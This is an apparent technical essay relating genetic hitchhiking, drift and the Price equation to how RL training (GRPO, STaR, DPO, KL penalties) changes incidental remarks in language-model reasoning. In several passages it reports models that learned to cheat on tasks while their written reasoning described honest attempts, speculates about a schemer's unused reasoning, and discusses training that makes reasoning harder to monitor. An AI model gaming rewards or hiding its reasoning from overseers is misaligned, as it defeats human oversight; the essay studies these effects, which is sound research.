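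Other factors probably explain the rest. *Half a Century of Controversy*, a review, lists as possible causes population crashes from which species with large populations never fully recover, and lower mutation rates in species with a large N_e. Roberts and Josephs (2025) suggest in *k-mer-based diversity scales with population size proxies more than nucleotide diversity* that standard methods also miss some of the diversity in plants. Genetic draft can outweigh drift in large populations, but it doesn't account for most of the paradox.

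### The same neutral rate, but different selected ones

Although sweeps strongly affect neutral variants, linkage doesn't change how often these variants fix in the long run. The rate still equals the mutation rate. Draghi, Parsons and Plotkin (2011) explain that a neutral mutation can't influence which of today's copies becomes the ancestor of all later ones, so its chance of occurring in that copy is still 1/N.

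This argument holds whether the successful copy was lucky or carried a favourable mutation at the next gene. Sweeps shorten the wait for fixation and make fixations come in bursts, since several neutral variants on the same chromosome can rise together. They also eliminate other neutral variants in the same bursts, so the average chance of fixing stays at 1/N. A neutral variant already known to sit beside a spreading mutation has an excellent chance of fixing, but the 1/N average also includes all the variants that were somewhere else.

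Birky and Walsh showed in 1988 that linkage to selected sites doesn't change the rate at which neutral mutations fix, but makes slightly harmful mutations fix more often and favourable ones less often. They showed that this holds whether the mutations at the selected sites are helpful or harmful. *Effect of background selection against deleterious mutations on weakly selected linked variants* notes that they gave no explicit formulas for the size of these effects. Kimura's formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose a population has 10,000 gene copies and sweeps reduce its N_e to 1,000, which would take one fully linked sweep about every 1,100 generations. The table gives the long-run rate of fixation as a multiple of the mutation rate.

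| Effect of the mutation | N_e = 10,000 | N_e = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers reproduction by 0.1% | 0.00000004 | 0.31 |
| Neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Raises reproduction by 0.1% | 20 | 2.3 |

These figures are only approximate, since draft isn't quite the same as a smaller N_e. Under draft, whether a variant with a small effect spreads depends less on that effect and more on which chromosome it happens to be on, so harmful, neutral and helpful variants fix at more similar rates. Harmful mutations are far more common than helpful ones, so Birky and Walsh expected recombination to slow molecular evolution overall while speeding up adaptive evolution.

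Harmful variants can also rise to high frequency without becoming fixed. In the simulations in *Evidence for Hitchhiking of Deleterious Mutations within the Human Genome*, a single sweep reduced the total number of harmful variants in the region but, at intermediate rates of recombination, increased the number at high frequency. The sweep also removed a smaller share of the harmful variants than of the neutral ones, so harmful variants made up a larger share of those that remained.

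### Hill-Robertson interference

Selection at one site makes selection at linked sites less effective. This is called the Hill-Robertson effect, after William Hill and Alan Robertson, who described it in 1966. The clearest case is when two favourable mutations arise at about the same time on different copies of the same chromosome. Without recombination, no copy can inherit both, so one mutation must displace the other, and the displaced mutation is lost unless it occurs again on a copy that carries the first. Recombination can put both mutations on one copy, and the more often it happens, the more likely both are to fix.

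A weakly favourable mutation is especially vulnerable to sweeps by stronger ones, because with an advantage of s it needs roughly 1/s generations to become common. If a stronger mutation sweeps through before then, the weaker one will probably be on a chromosome that lacks it. *The reduction in fixation probability caused by substitutions at linked loci* derives a threshold for a population without recombination. When sweeps occur at a rate per generation greater than s, a mutation with advantage s has about the same chance of fixing as a neutral one. For an advantage of 0.1%, the threshold is one sweep every thousand generations. When sweeps are much rarer than that, the mutation is far more likely to fix than a neutral one, though its chance is still lower than the 2s it would have without sweeps.

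In microbes that reproduce without sex, the competition between lineages with different favourable mutations is called clonal interference. Neher's review explains that, as a result, a larger population adapts only slightly faster, because more favourable mutations arise in it but most are lost in competition with each other. Experiments with viruses confirmed this prediction.

In 2013, Lang and colleagues observed hitchhiking and clonal interference together in forty yeast populations, which they sequenced repeatedly over 1,000 generations. Mutations tended to spread together in groups, and several groups often competed in the same population. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* covers a period ten times as long. The researchers sequenced 90 populations at six points in time. In populations with one copy of each chromosome,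 they counted a mutation as fixed if it reached a frequency of at least 90% and never fell below that again. Every population kept fixing mutations throughout the experiment, but groups of mutations often reached a high frequency and then died out because another group outcompeted them.

Six samples over 10,000 generations will have missed many of the quicker rises and falls in mutation frequency. Frequencies alone also can't show which mutations in a group caused its success, because a useful mutation and its passengers follow the same curve. To tell them apart, researchers need other evidence, such as the same gene mutating repeatedly in separate populations, or a test of each mutation by itself.

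### Useless bits in a genetic algorithm

Hitchhiking can also happen in a genetic algorithm, a computer search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually strings of zeros and ones. The algorithm scores each string, copies the better strings more often, and makes new ones through occasional random changes and crossover, in which two parent strings swap segments. *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, by Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, presents a family of test problems designed to find out when genetic algorithms work well.

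In the first of these problems, R1, each string has 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. Mitchell and colleagues give a string 8 points for every block made up entirely of ones and no points for an unfinished block, even one with seven ones. The problem should suit a genetic algorithm, because different strings can complete different blocks and crossover can then combine them.

A much simpler method, a hill climber, was faster than the genetic algorithm on a Royal Road problem. *When will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing* (Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, 1993) later analysed this hill climber, which keeps a single string, flips one random bit at a time, and accepts the change unless the score goes down.

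Forrest and Mitchell traced part of the genetic algorithm's trouble to hitchhiking. When one string completes a new block, its copies soon fill the population, along with any 0s in its unfinished blocks. Those 0s don't raise the score, but they replace the 1s that other strings had in the same positions, so the population loses much of what it could have used to complete the remaining blocks.

Maynard Smith and Haigh's exact formula shows how severe this can be. For example, a population might have 128 strings, a winning string that leaves twice as many copies as its rivals, and crossover that cuts every pair of parents at one random point. Half of the strings have a one in the position right next to the new block, but the winner has a zero there. By the time the block has spread to every string, the share with a one in that position drops from 50% to about 5%. At a position 32 bits away,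 crossover separates the bit from the block so often that the share falls only to about 47%.

Mitchell and colleagues also analysed an idealised genetic algorithm that was significantly faster than the hill climber. It draws a fresh random string at every step and copies any block it hasn't found before into a single saved string. Zeros elsewhere in the new string can't spread, because the algorithm never copies them. But the blocks worth keeping have to be specified in advance, whereas an ordinary genetic algorithm uses only the total score.

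## The view that incidental computations average out

A remark that has nothing to do with the answer should appear as often in failed attempts as in successful ones. Training makes it more likely after a success and less likely after a failure, so over many attempts these effects should cancel out. Accounts of how useless text spreads often mention only the successes. For example, *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) suggests that some of the odd, repetitive text in reasoning models consists of "spandrels", by-products with no function, and explains them by noting that every action in a successful attempt becomes a little more likely. But useless habits also occur in failed attempts, where every action becomes a little less likely.

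### The expected update is a covariance

Suppose the log-odds of the remark, z, is a parameter of its own that affects nothing else in the model. As before, y is 1 if a rollout contains the remark and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the probability that it does. Writing A for the advantage, the update is Δz = αA(y − p). Since the average of y is p, the expected update is

E[Δz] = α (E[Ay] − p E[A]) = α Cov(A, y)

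The covariance is positive if the remark tends to occur with high advantages and negative if it tends to occur with low ones. If the advantage is independent of the remark, E[Ay] = p E[A], so the expected update is zero.

For a yes-or-no trait the same result can be written as

E[Δz] = α p(1−p) s

where s is the mean advantage of rollouts with the remark minus the mean advantage of those without it. *Rate or Fate?* derives this expression for the choice between right and wrong answers.

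GRPO calculates each advantage from the rewards of the whole group, but the proof still works. The advantages depend only on the rewards, and if the remark is unrelated to reward, knowing every reward in the group doesn't help to guess which rollouts contain it. So y − p still averages zero for each rollout, whatever the rewards were. This is why the three chances of a small rise and the one chance of a larger fall cancelled in the earlier group of four. (The zero is exact for the log-odds and only approximate for p. In that example p averages 0.253 after the update, up from 0.25, and the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate.)

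In a real model, the probability of the remark depends on the prompt and the text so far, so the proof applies to each situation separately, using the probability in that situation. A remark that is more common on easy prompts gets no expected push from the high success rate there, because the update compares y with the p for that prompt. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to an introductory course on reinforcement learning, gives a closely related proof that reward arriving before an action adds nothing to the expected update for that action, because the action could not have influenced that reward. The same reasoning applies to a remark that can't influence the grade.

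Another proof starts from the objective. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO performs noisy gradient ascent on arcsin √q, where q is the probability of a correct answer. This function's slope is proportional to 1/√(q(1−q)), which corresponds to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. If changing z doesn't change q, it doesn't change arcsin √q either, so the expected gradient in that direction is zero. Giving every token the reward of the whole response is therefore less of a mistake than it looks. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) offers a theoretical justification for this practice in both PPO and GRPO.

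### The parallel with the Price equation

George Price, an American who took up evolutionary theory in London in the late 1960s, published a similar formula for natural selection in 1970. Let w be the number of offspring an individual leaves, w̄ its average, and y the individual's value for some trait. Then

change in the average of y = Cov(w, y)/w̄ + E[w d]/w̄

where d is the difference between the average trait value of an individual's offspring and the individual's own. The first term is selection. The second covers changes in transmission, such as mutation, and is zero for a gene variant that parents pass on unaltered. If carriers of the variant leave 1+s offspring for each one that others leave, the covariance is p(1−p)s. For small s this gives the expected change in Kimura's equation, s p(1−p).

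The training formula replaces offspring in the Price equation with the advantage, and frequency with log-odds. A small change in the log-odds z changes the frequency p by p(1−p) times as much, so the expected change in p is about αs[p(1−p)]². *Rate or Fate?* has the same squared factor. Rare traits therefore respond to selection much more slowly in training than in a population. For a given s, a gene variant at 1% gains frequency about 1/25 as fast as one at 50%, while for a behaviour in training the ratio is about 1/640.

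Price's equation uses the number of offspring each individual actually left, so its covariance includes luck. If the carriers of a neutral variant happen to leave more offspring than average, the covariance for that generation is positive. GRPO's updates also include luck. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the update to z is α times the covariance between advantage and remark within the group. If the remark is neutral, the expected covariance is zero, but the covariance in a particular group can still be nonzero, as it was in the group of four.

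### Behavioural selection

In alignment writing, this view is mostly a background assumption. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as a process in which patterns of thought persist if the behaviour they produce gets them selected. *Physics of RL* states the simplest version, that "a cognitive pattern that correlates with high reward will increase" during training, and sets subtler mechanisms aside in a footnote. On this account, nothing would make a pattern without such a correlation more or less common.

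Some evidence supports the covariance rule. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (Biddulph, 2025) discusses an experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues in which a model approved or rejected loan applications and was rewarded according to a hidden rule. One rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, and another was to approve those with a negative one. Before training, a model that mentioned net income would probably treat a high income as a reason to approve, which is correct under the first rule and wrong under the second. Across the rules tested, training tended to make the model mention the relevant attribute more often if using it had initially correlated with correct answers, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones.

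The formula predicts that direction. But the mentions were not incidental at the start, because saying that an applicant has a good income makes approval more likely. The comparison supports the rule for traits that correlate with reward, but does not show whether a trait with zero correlation stays unchanged.

The written reasoning became largely unnecessary. In another version of the loan task, the trained model followed the hidden rule 99.5% of the time when it reasoned first. When Arditi forced it to answer immediately, it still followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% when the instructions asked only for a recommendation. Biddulph attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. If so, the model could apply the rule without writing out its reasoning, and both ways of answering earned the same reward.

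Biddulph concludes that nothing then pushes the model to drop the useless text. This also follows from the formula, since zero covariance means no expected change in either direction. Redwood Research's suggestion that a schemer's unused reasoning might atrophy is a stronger claim, because atrophy requires some pressure against that reasoning. A penalty on long responses is one such pressure, and would make s negative for any remark that uses tokens without helping. One commenter on Biddulph's post guesses that such a penalty would eliminate most of the useless text. But a length penalty can't directly affect a computation that never runs during training. That computation would have to fade through weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly, or because other learning overwrites the weights it uses.

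### Baselines and groups with equal rewards

*A theory regarding the cause of strange words in the CoT* proposes that strange words become more common because the average reward rises during training, which reinforces each occurrence more strongly. Subtracting a baseline prevents this. If the baseline equals the average reward and the success rate rises from 50% to 90%, the advantage of a success (before any scaling) falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

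Even without a baseline, training would not favor or discourage the words on average. Suppose every rollout earns a reward of 1 and a strange word appears in a quarter of them. Each rollout with the word raises z by 0.75α, and each rollout without it lowers z by 0.25α, because rewarding a rollout without the word makes leaving it out more likely. Rollouts without the word are three times as common, so the average change in z is zero.

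The baseline does reduce the noise. At a 90% success rate, the average squared reward is 0.9, and subtracting the mean first reduces this to 0.09. The variance of the updates to a neutral remark falls by the same factor of ten. The baseline mostly removes credit that all the rollouts on a prompt share because the prompt is easy. GRPO then restores much of the noise by dividing by the standard deviation, which scales the advantages back up in any group with mixed results.

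When all the rollouts in a group receive the same reward, the group adds no noise because it produces no update. With 16 rollouts per prompt, about 19% of groups are entirely correct when the success rate is 90%, and about 85% when it is 99%. Prompts that the model never solves have no effect either. The frequency of neutral remarks therefore changes mainly through prompts that the model solves only some of the time, and it changes less as fewer of those prompts remain.

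### The pull of a KL penalty

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is based on the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which for a single yes-or-no trait with starting probability p₀ is

D = p ln(p/p₀) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−p₀))

It is zero when p = p₀ and positive otherwise. If β is the strength of the penalty and z₀ the starting log-odds, differentiating D with respect to z gives the expected update for a neutral remark:

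E[Δz] = −αβ p(1−p)(z − z₀)

This pulls the remark back towards its starting frequency from either side, much as steady migration from a large mainland keeps an island's gene frequencies close to the mainland's. But the pull is weak near the extremes. For a remark that started at 25%, it is 0.36αβ when the remark has risen to 60% and only 0.06αβ at 99%. A KL penalty is therefore better at preventing a remark from becoming nearly universal than at reducing its frequency afterwards.

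*Rate or Fate?* finds the same equilibrium for an uninformative grader, one that passes wrong answers as often as right ones. Without a penalty, the expected change in the frequency of wrong answers is zero, whatever that frequency is. With a penalty of any strength, the only stable frequency is the one in the reference model. When the grader is informative, the penalty holds the frequency of wrong answers above zero but below its starting value.

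Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove a related result for several equally good answers and one bad one. If REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good answers keep their starting proportions relative to each other. At equilibrium, the reward minus β ln(p/p₀) is the same for every answer, where β is the weight of the KL penalty and p₀ and p are the answer's initial and final probabilities. Answers with equal rewards therefore grow by the same factor. For example, take two correct solutions that start at 60% and 20% and a wrong one at 20%. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and β = 0.5, they end at about 72.5%, 24.2% and 3.3%, so the ratio between the correct ones is still three to one. The theorem doesn't cover GRPO. It also assumes convergence, whereas with a fixed learning rate, random updates would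 keep moving the policy around the equilibrium.

Preserving the starting frequency also preserves useless behaviour that was already there. A commenter on 1a3orn's post mentions a simulated lunar lander that keeps firing its rockets at random after landing, to stay close to its original random policy. Something similar may happen to written reasoning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with a KL penalty learned to cheat on their tasks, while their reasoning described honest attempts to solve them. The reward may have changed what the models did while the penalty kept their written reasoning near its starting form.

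Many runs that train reasoning models leave out the KL penalty. Chu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *GPG*, present a minimal method with no reference model and no KL constraint, and *Rate or Fate?* sets β to zero in its experiments to isolate the effect of reward. The expected update for a neutral remark is still zero in such runs, but nothing pulls the remark's probability back if it drifts.

### From the average run to a single run

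A neutral gene variant in the Wright-Fisher model also has an expected change of zero, yet it always ends at a frequency of 0 or 1. So the proof alone doesn't establish that a remark's frequency will stay the same. If a thousand training runs began with the remark in 25% of rollouts, the average could still be 25% at the end because 250 models always made the remark and 750 never did. A developer usually trains one model and gets one of these outcomes.

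A remark that has become common by luck also doesn't tend to become rarer later, because the next update starts from the new frequency. In practice, how much a remark's frequency changes by chance depends on the number of rollouts and the learning rate. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained a maths model with random rewards, for which the true policy gradient is exactly zero, and found that GRPO improved its performance on one random seed and reduced it on another. They attribute this to shortcuts in GRPO such as clipping, which can make the expected update differ from zero, so chance alone may not explain the result.

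The proof also works only if the remark has its own parameter, and in a language model nearly everything shares weights. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes how training a model to give safe-looking answers could make its reasoning look safe too, because the same network produces both. Dang and colleagues prove that without a KL penalty, one of several equally good answers eventually ends up with all the probability. In their model, the answers share a fixed total probability, so their log-odds aren't independent.

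Even with separate parameters, a remark can become more common because the situations that prompt it become more common. Suppose a model writes "this is easy" after 40% of its correct derivations and 5% of its wrong ones, and the remark has no effect on the final answer. If training raises the share of correct derivations from 50% to 90%, the share of rollouts containing the remark rises from 22.5% to 36.5%, although the model is no more likely to make it after any given derivation.

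Exact independence from reward is also hard to establish. According to Meta's report on one of its coding models, quoted by another commenter on 1a3orn's post, gibberish usually lowers reward and so declines early in training, but it can increase later when some successful rollouts happen to contain it. The covariance rule predicts the early decline. The later increase could be due to chance, or gibberish could by then correlate with success, and the quoted passage doesn't show which.

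An average effect too small to detect can also hide strong selection on a rare trait. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a case where graders had accidentally seen a model's written reasoning in 1.5% of rollouts. The developer's data showed no measurable effect on the grades. In the review's hypothetical example, the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader marks down only those. If the penalty were half a point, the average grade in the affected rollouts would fall by just 0.0005 points, but rollouts that mentioned such goals would score half a point less than the others. Because only 1.5% of rollouts were affected, the gap over all rollouts would be about 0.0075 points. Redwood thinks that in a very large training run, effects too small to measure could plausibly make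 the model's reasoning substantially harder to monitor.

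## The view that sampling noise fixes them as genetic drift does

When the training updates to a neutral remark's probability average zero, whether the remark becomes common or disappears in a single training run depends on noise. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar describe this noise with the equation geneticists use for drift.

### Correct answers without noise

For any one prompt, a model can write a huge but finite number of responses. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar treat the policy as a list of probabilities, with p_i for response i. They then ask how training changes the ratio between two correct responses, a and b:

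d/dt log(p_a/p_b) = φ_a − φ_b − ε log(p_a/p_b)

Here φ_a and φ_b are the scores that the training method in effect gives the two responses. The last term comes from an entropy bonus of strength ε, which rewards the model for spreading its probability widely and so pulls the ratio back towards 1. The table compares three methods without the bonus. In it, q is the total probability of correct responses.

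| Method | φ_a − φ_b | Result without noise |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | (p_a − p_b)/q | The commoner response takes over |
| GRPO | 0 | The ratio stays the same |
| DPO | g(log p_a) − g(log p_b), where g is a decreasing function | The two become equally common |

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) samples solutions, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. Suppose a model starts out giving correct response a 60% of the time, correct response b 20% of the time and wrong responses the other 20%. Under GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the wrong responses disappear and a and b keep their three-to-one ratio, ending at 75% and 25%. Under STaR, a reaches 100%, and under DPO, a and b approach 50% each.

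The STaR result looks too strong. If every response is correct, STaR filters nothing out and trains the model on a sample of its own output, which on average contains each response in its existing proportion. According to *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), such retraining is exactly Wright-Fisher drift for a model of single-word frequencies, if each new body of text fully replaces the old one. The table shows a deterministic takeover because the STaR score includes the response's own frequency, so common responses benefit twice.

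The result that GRPO gives no correct answer a systematic advantage over another also depends on how the model turns scores into probabilities. With an ordinary softmax gradient, *Rate or Fate?* derives a systematic advantage for the more common correct answer. But if GRPO's result holds, it also applies to incidental remarks within answers. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar extend their equations to groups of responses, such as those that mention the grader and those that don't. Under GRPO, the ratio between two groups changes in proportion to the difference in their success rates, which is zero for a neutral remark.

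### The equation with noise

To include sampling, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add a random term:

dp_i = F_i(p) dt + (1/√B) (√p_i dW_i − p_i Σ_k √p_k dW_k)

F_i(p) is the expected change in the probability of response i. Each dW_k is an independent random shock for one possible response, and √p_i dW_i represents how much more or less often response i is drawn, by chance, than its probability implies. The sum over k adds these chance terms across all responses, and subtracting a share p_i of that total keeps the probabilities adding to 1. The factor 1/√B makes the noise smaller in bigger batches, so quadrupling the batch size halves it.

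The variance of the random part follows from the fact that the shocks are independent. The first piece contributes p_i, the overlap between the two pieces contributes −2p_i², and the second piece contributes p_i². The total, divided by B, is

p_i(1−p_i)/B per unit of time

This is the one-step variance of the Wright-Fisher model, with the batch size B in place of the number of gene copies. When F_i is zero, it follows, as for neutral variants, that one response eventually takes over, and each response's chance of doing so equals its starting probability. The formula still holds when responses are merged into two groups, so it also applies to the remark.

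The equation doesn't specify how many updates make up one unit of time, and the answer matters a great deal. In the paper's appendix, the update behind the equation is

new p = p + η (F(p) + N/B − p)

where N counts how often each response appears in the batch and η is the learning rate. The random part of one update therefore has variance η²p(1−p)/B. Since F is also multiplied by η, one unit of time in the equation is 1/η updates, during which the variance adds up to (η/B)p(1−p). So the noise factor should be √(η/B) rather than 1/√B, and the appendix does use that form.

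With B = 64 and η = 0.1, reading the main equation as one update per unit of time would give an effective population size of 64, whereas the appendix's update gives B/η², or 6,400. The appendix also states that the noise persists as η approaches zero if η/B approaches a positive number. That can't happen with real batches, because B is at least 1, so η/B also approaches zero. The equation is better understood as an approximation for learning rates that are small but not vanishing. For a neutral response, noise still eventually determines the outcome, but this takes a number of updates proportional to 1/η², while selection takes a number proportional to 1/η.

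Fixation also requires that nothing preserve rare responses. An entropy bonus preserves them, much as recurrent mutation keeps reintroducing lost gene variants. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar find that with any positive ε, the probabilities keep fluctuating in a stable pattern. If ε is small, the policy has little diversity most of the time, but no response is permanently lost.

### Twelve responses in simulation

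Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested their predictions on an artificial problem with twelve possible responses. Four are wrong, and the other eight are correct and split among three strategies, in groups of three, three and two. They ran each method for 5,000 updates with five random seeds, and counted a run as fixed when one response averaged at least 75% over 50 updates and one strategy at least 90%.

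STaR collapsed onto one response almost immediately, and DPO evened out the three strategies early on. GRPO was much slower. With a batch of 16, the median run became fixed after about 4,700 updates, and with a batch of 64, no run became fixed within the 5,000 updates. Drift predicts that fixation takes longer with larger batches.

The numbers fit the drift account less well. With the stated learning rate of 0.15 and a batch of 16, the appendix's update has an effective population size of 16/0.15², or about 711. In a Wright-Fisher population, the average time for one variant to take over is at most 2N_e generations, however many variants there were at the start. That would be about 1,400 updates, less than a third of the reported figure. Fixation as the simulation defines it should come even sooner, because that definition is easier to meet than complete takeover.

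A more basic problem is that the experiment, as described, can't produce the reported fixation. The score given for GRPO is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of which other responses are in the batch. An update with that score is deterministic and leaves the ratios between correct responses unchanged. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also ran a version that samples groups of 8 to 32 responses and applies GRPO-like advantages to them, which would introduce noise. The simulation supports the direction of the batch-size effect, but it doesn't test the rate given by the Wright-Fisher equation.

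### Noise from a finite group

*Rate or Fate?* derives the same pattern of noise from the G rollouts that GRPO compares on one prompt. Let e be a list with a 1 for the answer that appears in a rollout and 0 for every other answer. Averaging e − p over the group gives the difference between the group's composition and the policy's. Its covariance is

(1/G)(Diag(p) − p pᵀ)

Diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and p pᵀ contains every product p_i p_j. So each answer's share of the group has variance p_i(1−p_i)/G, and the shares of any two answers have covariance −p_i p_j/G. The covariance is negative because a group with more copies of one answer has less room for the others. For an answer with a probability of 50%, a group of 16 contains eight copies on average, with a standard deviation of two.

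*Rate or Fate?* adds this genetic drift to the expected change as noise proportional to η/√G. It assumes that the advantages only rescale this noise by a factor of order one. That is reasonable while groups contain both right and wrong answers, but the factor can become very small once the rewards within most groups are equal, because those groups produce no update. The equation of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar has the same problem, since its noise stays at full strength even when every rollout earns the same reward. The covariance also describes changes to the model's logits (the raw scores that softmax converts into probabilities). For an ordinary softmax policy, this conversion makes the effective population size depend on p.

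Dang and colleagues avoid the first difficulty in part of their proof that one of several equally good answers takes over. In a group of G rollouts with both correct and incorrect answers, every correct rollout has the same advantage, which is at least 1/√(G−1). For a group of 16, the minimum is 0.26, when 15 rollouts are correct. These mixed groups therefore always produce some noise in the ratio between correct answers, however good the model has become, although they become rarer as it improves.

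Sampling noise is enough to break a tie. In a toy experiment in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, three correct tokens began with equal probability and GRPO still converged on one of them, though a systematic preference for whichever token got ahead may have driven the rest of the shift. The other tokens became so rare that the expected number of copies in a group was far below one, so they received almost no gradient and couldn't recover.

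Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result for GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO. They define a strategy as a set of responses that updates tend to strengthen or weaken together. They show that when learning rates are small and responses are long, nearly all the probability on a prompt will, with high probability, end up on a single strategy unless the model's accuracy collapses first. The theorem doesn't require the strategies to be equally rewarded, so ordinary selection could account for some of the concentration.

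Their experiments also point to something besides neutral drift. In two families of models and under five training recipes, including one with a KL penalty, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly. Drift among equally good answers wouldn't cause this, because exchanging one correct answer for another doesn't change accuracy. Huang and colleagues explain the drop by arguing that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to solve a varied set of problems. If so, a strategy that is neutral on one prompt can be essential on another.

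### Neutral bits in simpler algorithms

The most exact results on drift in a learning system come from estimation-of-distribution algorithms. These search for a good string of zeros and ones by keeping, for each position, a probability that it is a one, sampling strings from those probabilities, and adjusting the probabilities towards the best samples. Like a language model in training, such an algorithm keeps a distribution from one round to the next rather than a population, and changes it a little at a time.

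In population-based incremental learning, or PBIL, every probability starts at one half. In each round the algorithm samples λ strings, selects the μ best and updates each probability by

new p = (1−ρ)p + ρ(k/μ)

where k is the number of selected strings with a 1 in that position and ρ is the learning rate. If ρ is 0.1, the probability moves a tenth of the way towards the share of ones among the selected strings.

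Doerr and Zheng (2019), in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs*, study a neutral bit, one that never affects a string's score. Selection ignores this bit, so among the selected strings it behaves like μ independent tosses of a coin with bias p. The count k has mean μp and variance μp(1−p). The update multiplies k by ρ/μ, and a variance scales with the square of such a factor, so

expected change in p = 0

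variance of the change in p = (ρ/μ)² × μp(1−p) = (ρ²/μ) p(1−p)

Dividing p(1−p) by this variance gives the effective population size:

N_e = μ/ρ²

With ρ = 1, the algorithm discards the old probability, and the neutral bit follows the Wright-Fisher model with μ gene copies. A small ρ keeps most of the old probability, which greatly dilutes the sampling error. The number of strings sampled, λ, makes no difference because only the selected strings enter the update. The table uses Kimura's formula, 2N_e ln 2, for the average time to fixation from a starting probability of one half.

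| Selected strings (μ) | Learning rate (ρ) | N_e | Typical move per update at p = 0.5 | Updates to fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 0.0625 | 89 |
| 64 | 0.1 | 6,400 | 0.0063 | 8,900 |
| 64 | 0.01 | 640,000 | 0.0006 | 887,000 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 25,600 | 0.0031 | 35,500 |

Reducing the learning rate tenfold slows drift by a factor of 100, while selecting four times as many strings slows it only by a factor of four. But a lower learning rate also slows useful learning. Suppose strings with a 1 in some position are 1+s times as likely to be selected as the others. For small s, the expected change in p is about ρs p(1−p), so reducing ρ tenfold slows learning by a factor of 10, compared with 100 for drift. If we compare learning with drift, as in Kimura's formula, a bit is effectively neutral when s is much smaller than ρ/μ. For μ = 64, this threshold is about 0.0016 when ρ is 0.1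 and 0.016 when ρ is 1.

### How long fixation takes, with proof

Doerr and Zheng prove that the waiting times also match, up to a constant factor, which matching the one-step variance alone doesn't guarantee. In PBIL, the average time for a neutral bit's probability to leave the range from 1/4 to 3/4 is of order μ/ρ², and so is the average time for the bit to become effectively fixed.

The theorem establishes how the times grow with μ and ρ, but the constants in its proof are loose. For μ = 64 and ρ = 0.1, it guarantees that leaving the middle range takes at least about 50 updates on average, and that coming within about 0.1 percentage points of 0 or 1 takes at most about 175,000. Kimura's diffusion method gives the likely times, which are about 1,700 updates to leave the middle range and the 8,900 in the table for fixation.

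"Effectively fixed" needs a definition because, unless ρ is 1, PBIL never quite reaches 0 or 1. If no selected string contains a 1, the probability merely shrinks by a factor of 1−ρ. Doerr and Zheng therefore ask when the bit starts to show the same value in every later sample. Suppose the probability keeps shrinking in this way. The expected number of ones in all future selections is then

μp (1 + (1−ρ) + (1−ρ)² + …) = μp/ρ

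Once this total falls below about one, there is a good chance that a 1 will never appear again. In the example, the total falls below one when the probability reaches about 0.16%. In the retraining process described in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, by contrast, a word disappears permanently the first time a sample doesn't include it.

Doerr and Zheng also bound the chance of early movement. The probability that a neutral bit moves at least γ away from one half within T updates is at most

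2 exp(−γ²μ/(2ρ²T))

In the example, the chance of reaching 1/4 or 3/4 within 50 updates is below 4%. The more neutral bits there are, the sooner the first one will stray. *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (Doerr and Dufay, 2022) gives a period during which n independent neutral bits all very probably stay between 1/3 and 2/3, and the length of that period is inversely proportional to the logarithm of n. This matters for the comparison with language models because they have a great many incidental habits that could drift.

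The compact genetic algorithm, which is even simpler, samples two strings and, wherever they differ, moves the probability by 1/K towards the better string's value. At a neutral position the two strings differ with probability 2p(1−p), and the better one is equally likely to have either value. The variance of the change is therefore 2p(1−p)/K², which gives N_e = K²/2. Doerr and Zheng prove that the fixation time is of order K², with an average of at most 4K². Kimura's formula gives about 0.69K², or 6,900 updates for K = 100. K is usually called the "hypothetical population size", but a population that drifted at the same rate would have 5,000 gene copies when K = 100.

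### Positive and negative weights

Doerr and Dufay cover both algorithms with one update rule. The new probability is a weighted sum of the old one and the sampled bits, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. If γ_i is the weight on sample i, the variance for a neutral bit is p(1−p) times the sum of the γ_i², so

N_e = 1/(γ₁² + γ₂² + …)

Each update provably multiplies the expected value of p(1−p) by exactly 1 − 1/N_e, the rate at which a Wright-Fisher population loses variation.

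Allowing negative weights brings the rule closer to GRPO, which gives failed rollouts in a mixed group negative advantages. An algorithm could apply GRPO's advantages directly to the probability of the remark, giving each rollout the weight αA_i/G. In the earlier group of four, with three successes and one failure, the weights for α = 1 are 0.144 for each success and −0.433 for the failure. Their squares add up to 0.25, so N_e is 4. With α = 0.1, N_e is 400. Because GRPO scales the advantages in a mixed group to have a mean square of 1, N_e is G/α² for any such group.

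The one failed rollout accounts for three quarters of the sum of squares, and the three successes together account for the rest. Most of the drift in this group therefore depends on whether the remark happens to appear in the failure.

### The link to policy gradients

PBIL is closely related to the policy-gradient methods used on language models. Both make good samples more likely, but an ordinary gradient depends on the choice of parameters. For the same yes-or-no choice, it gives different updates depending on whether the parameter is the probability p or the log-odds z. The natural gradient removes this dependence by measuring each step by how much it changes the distribution.

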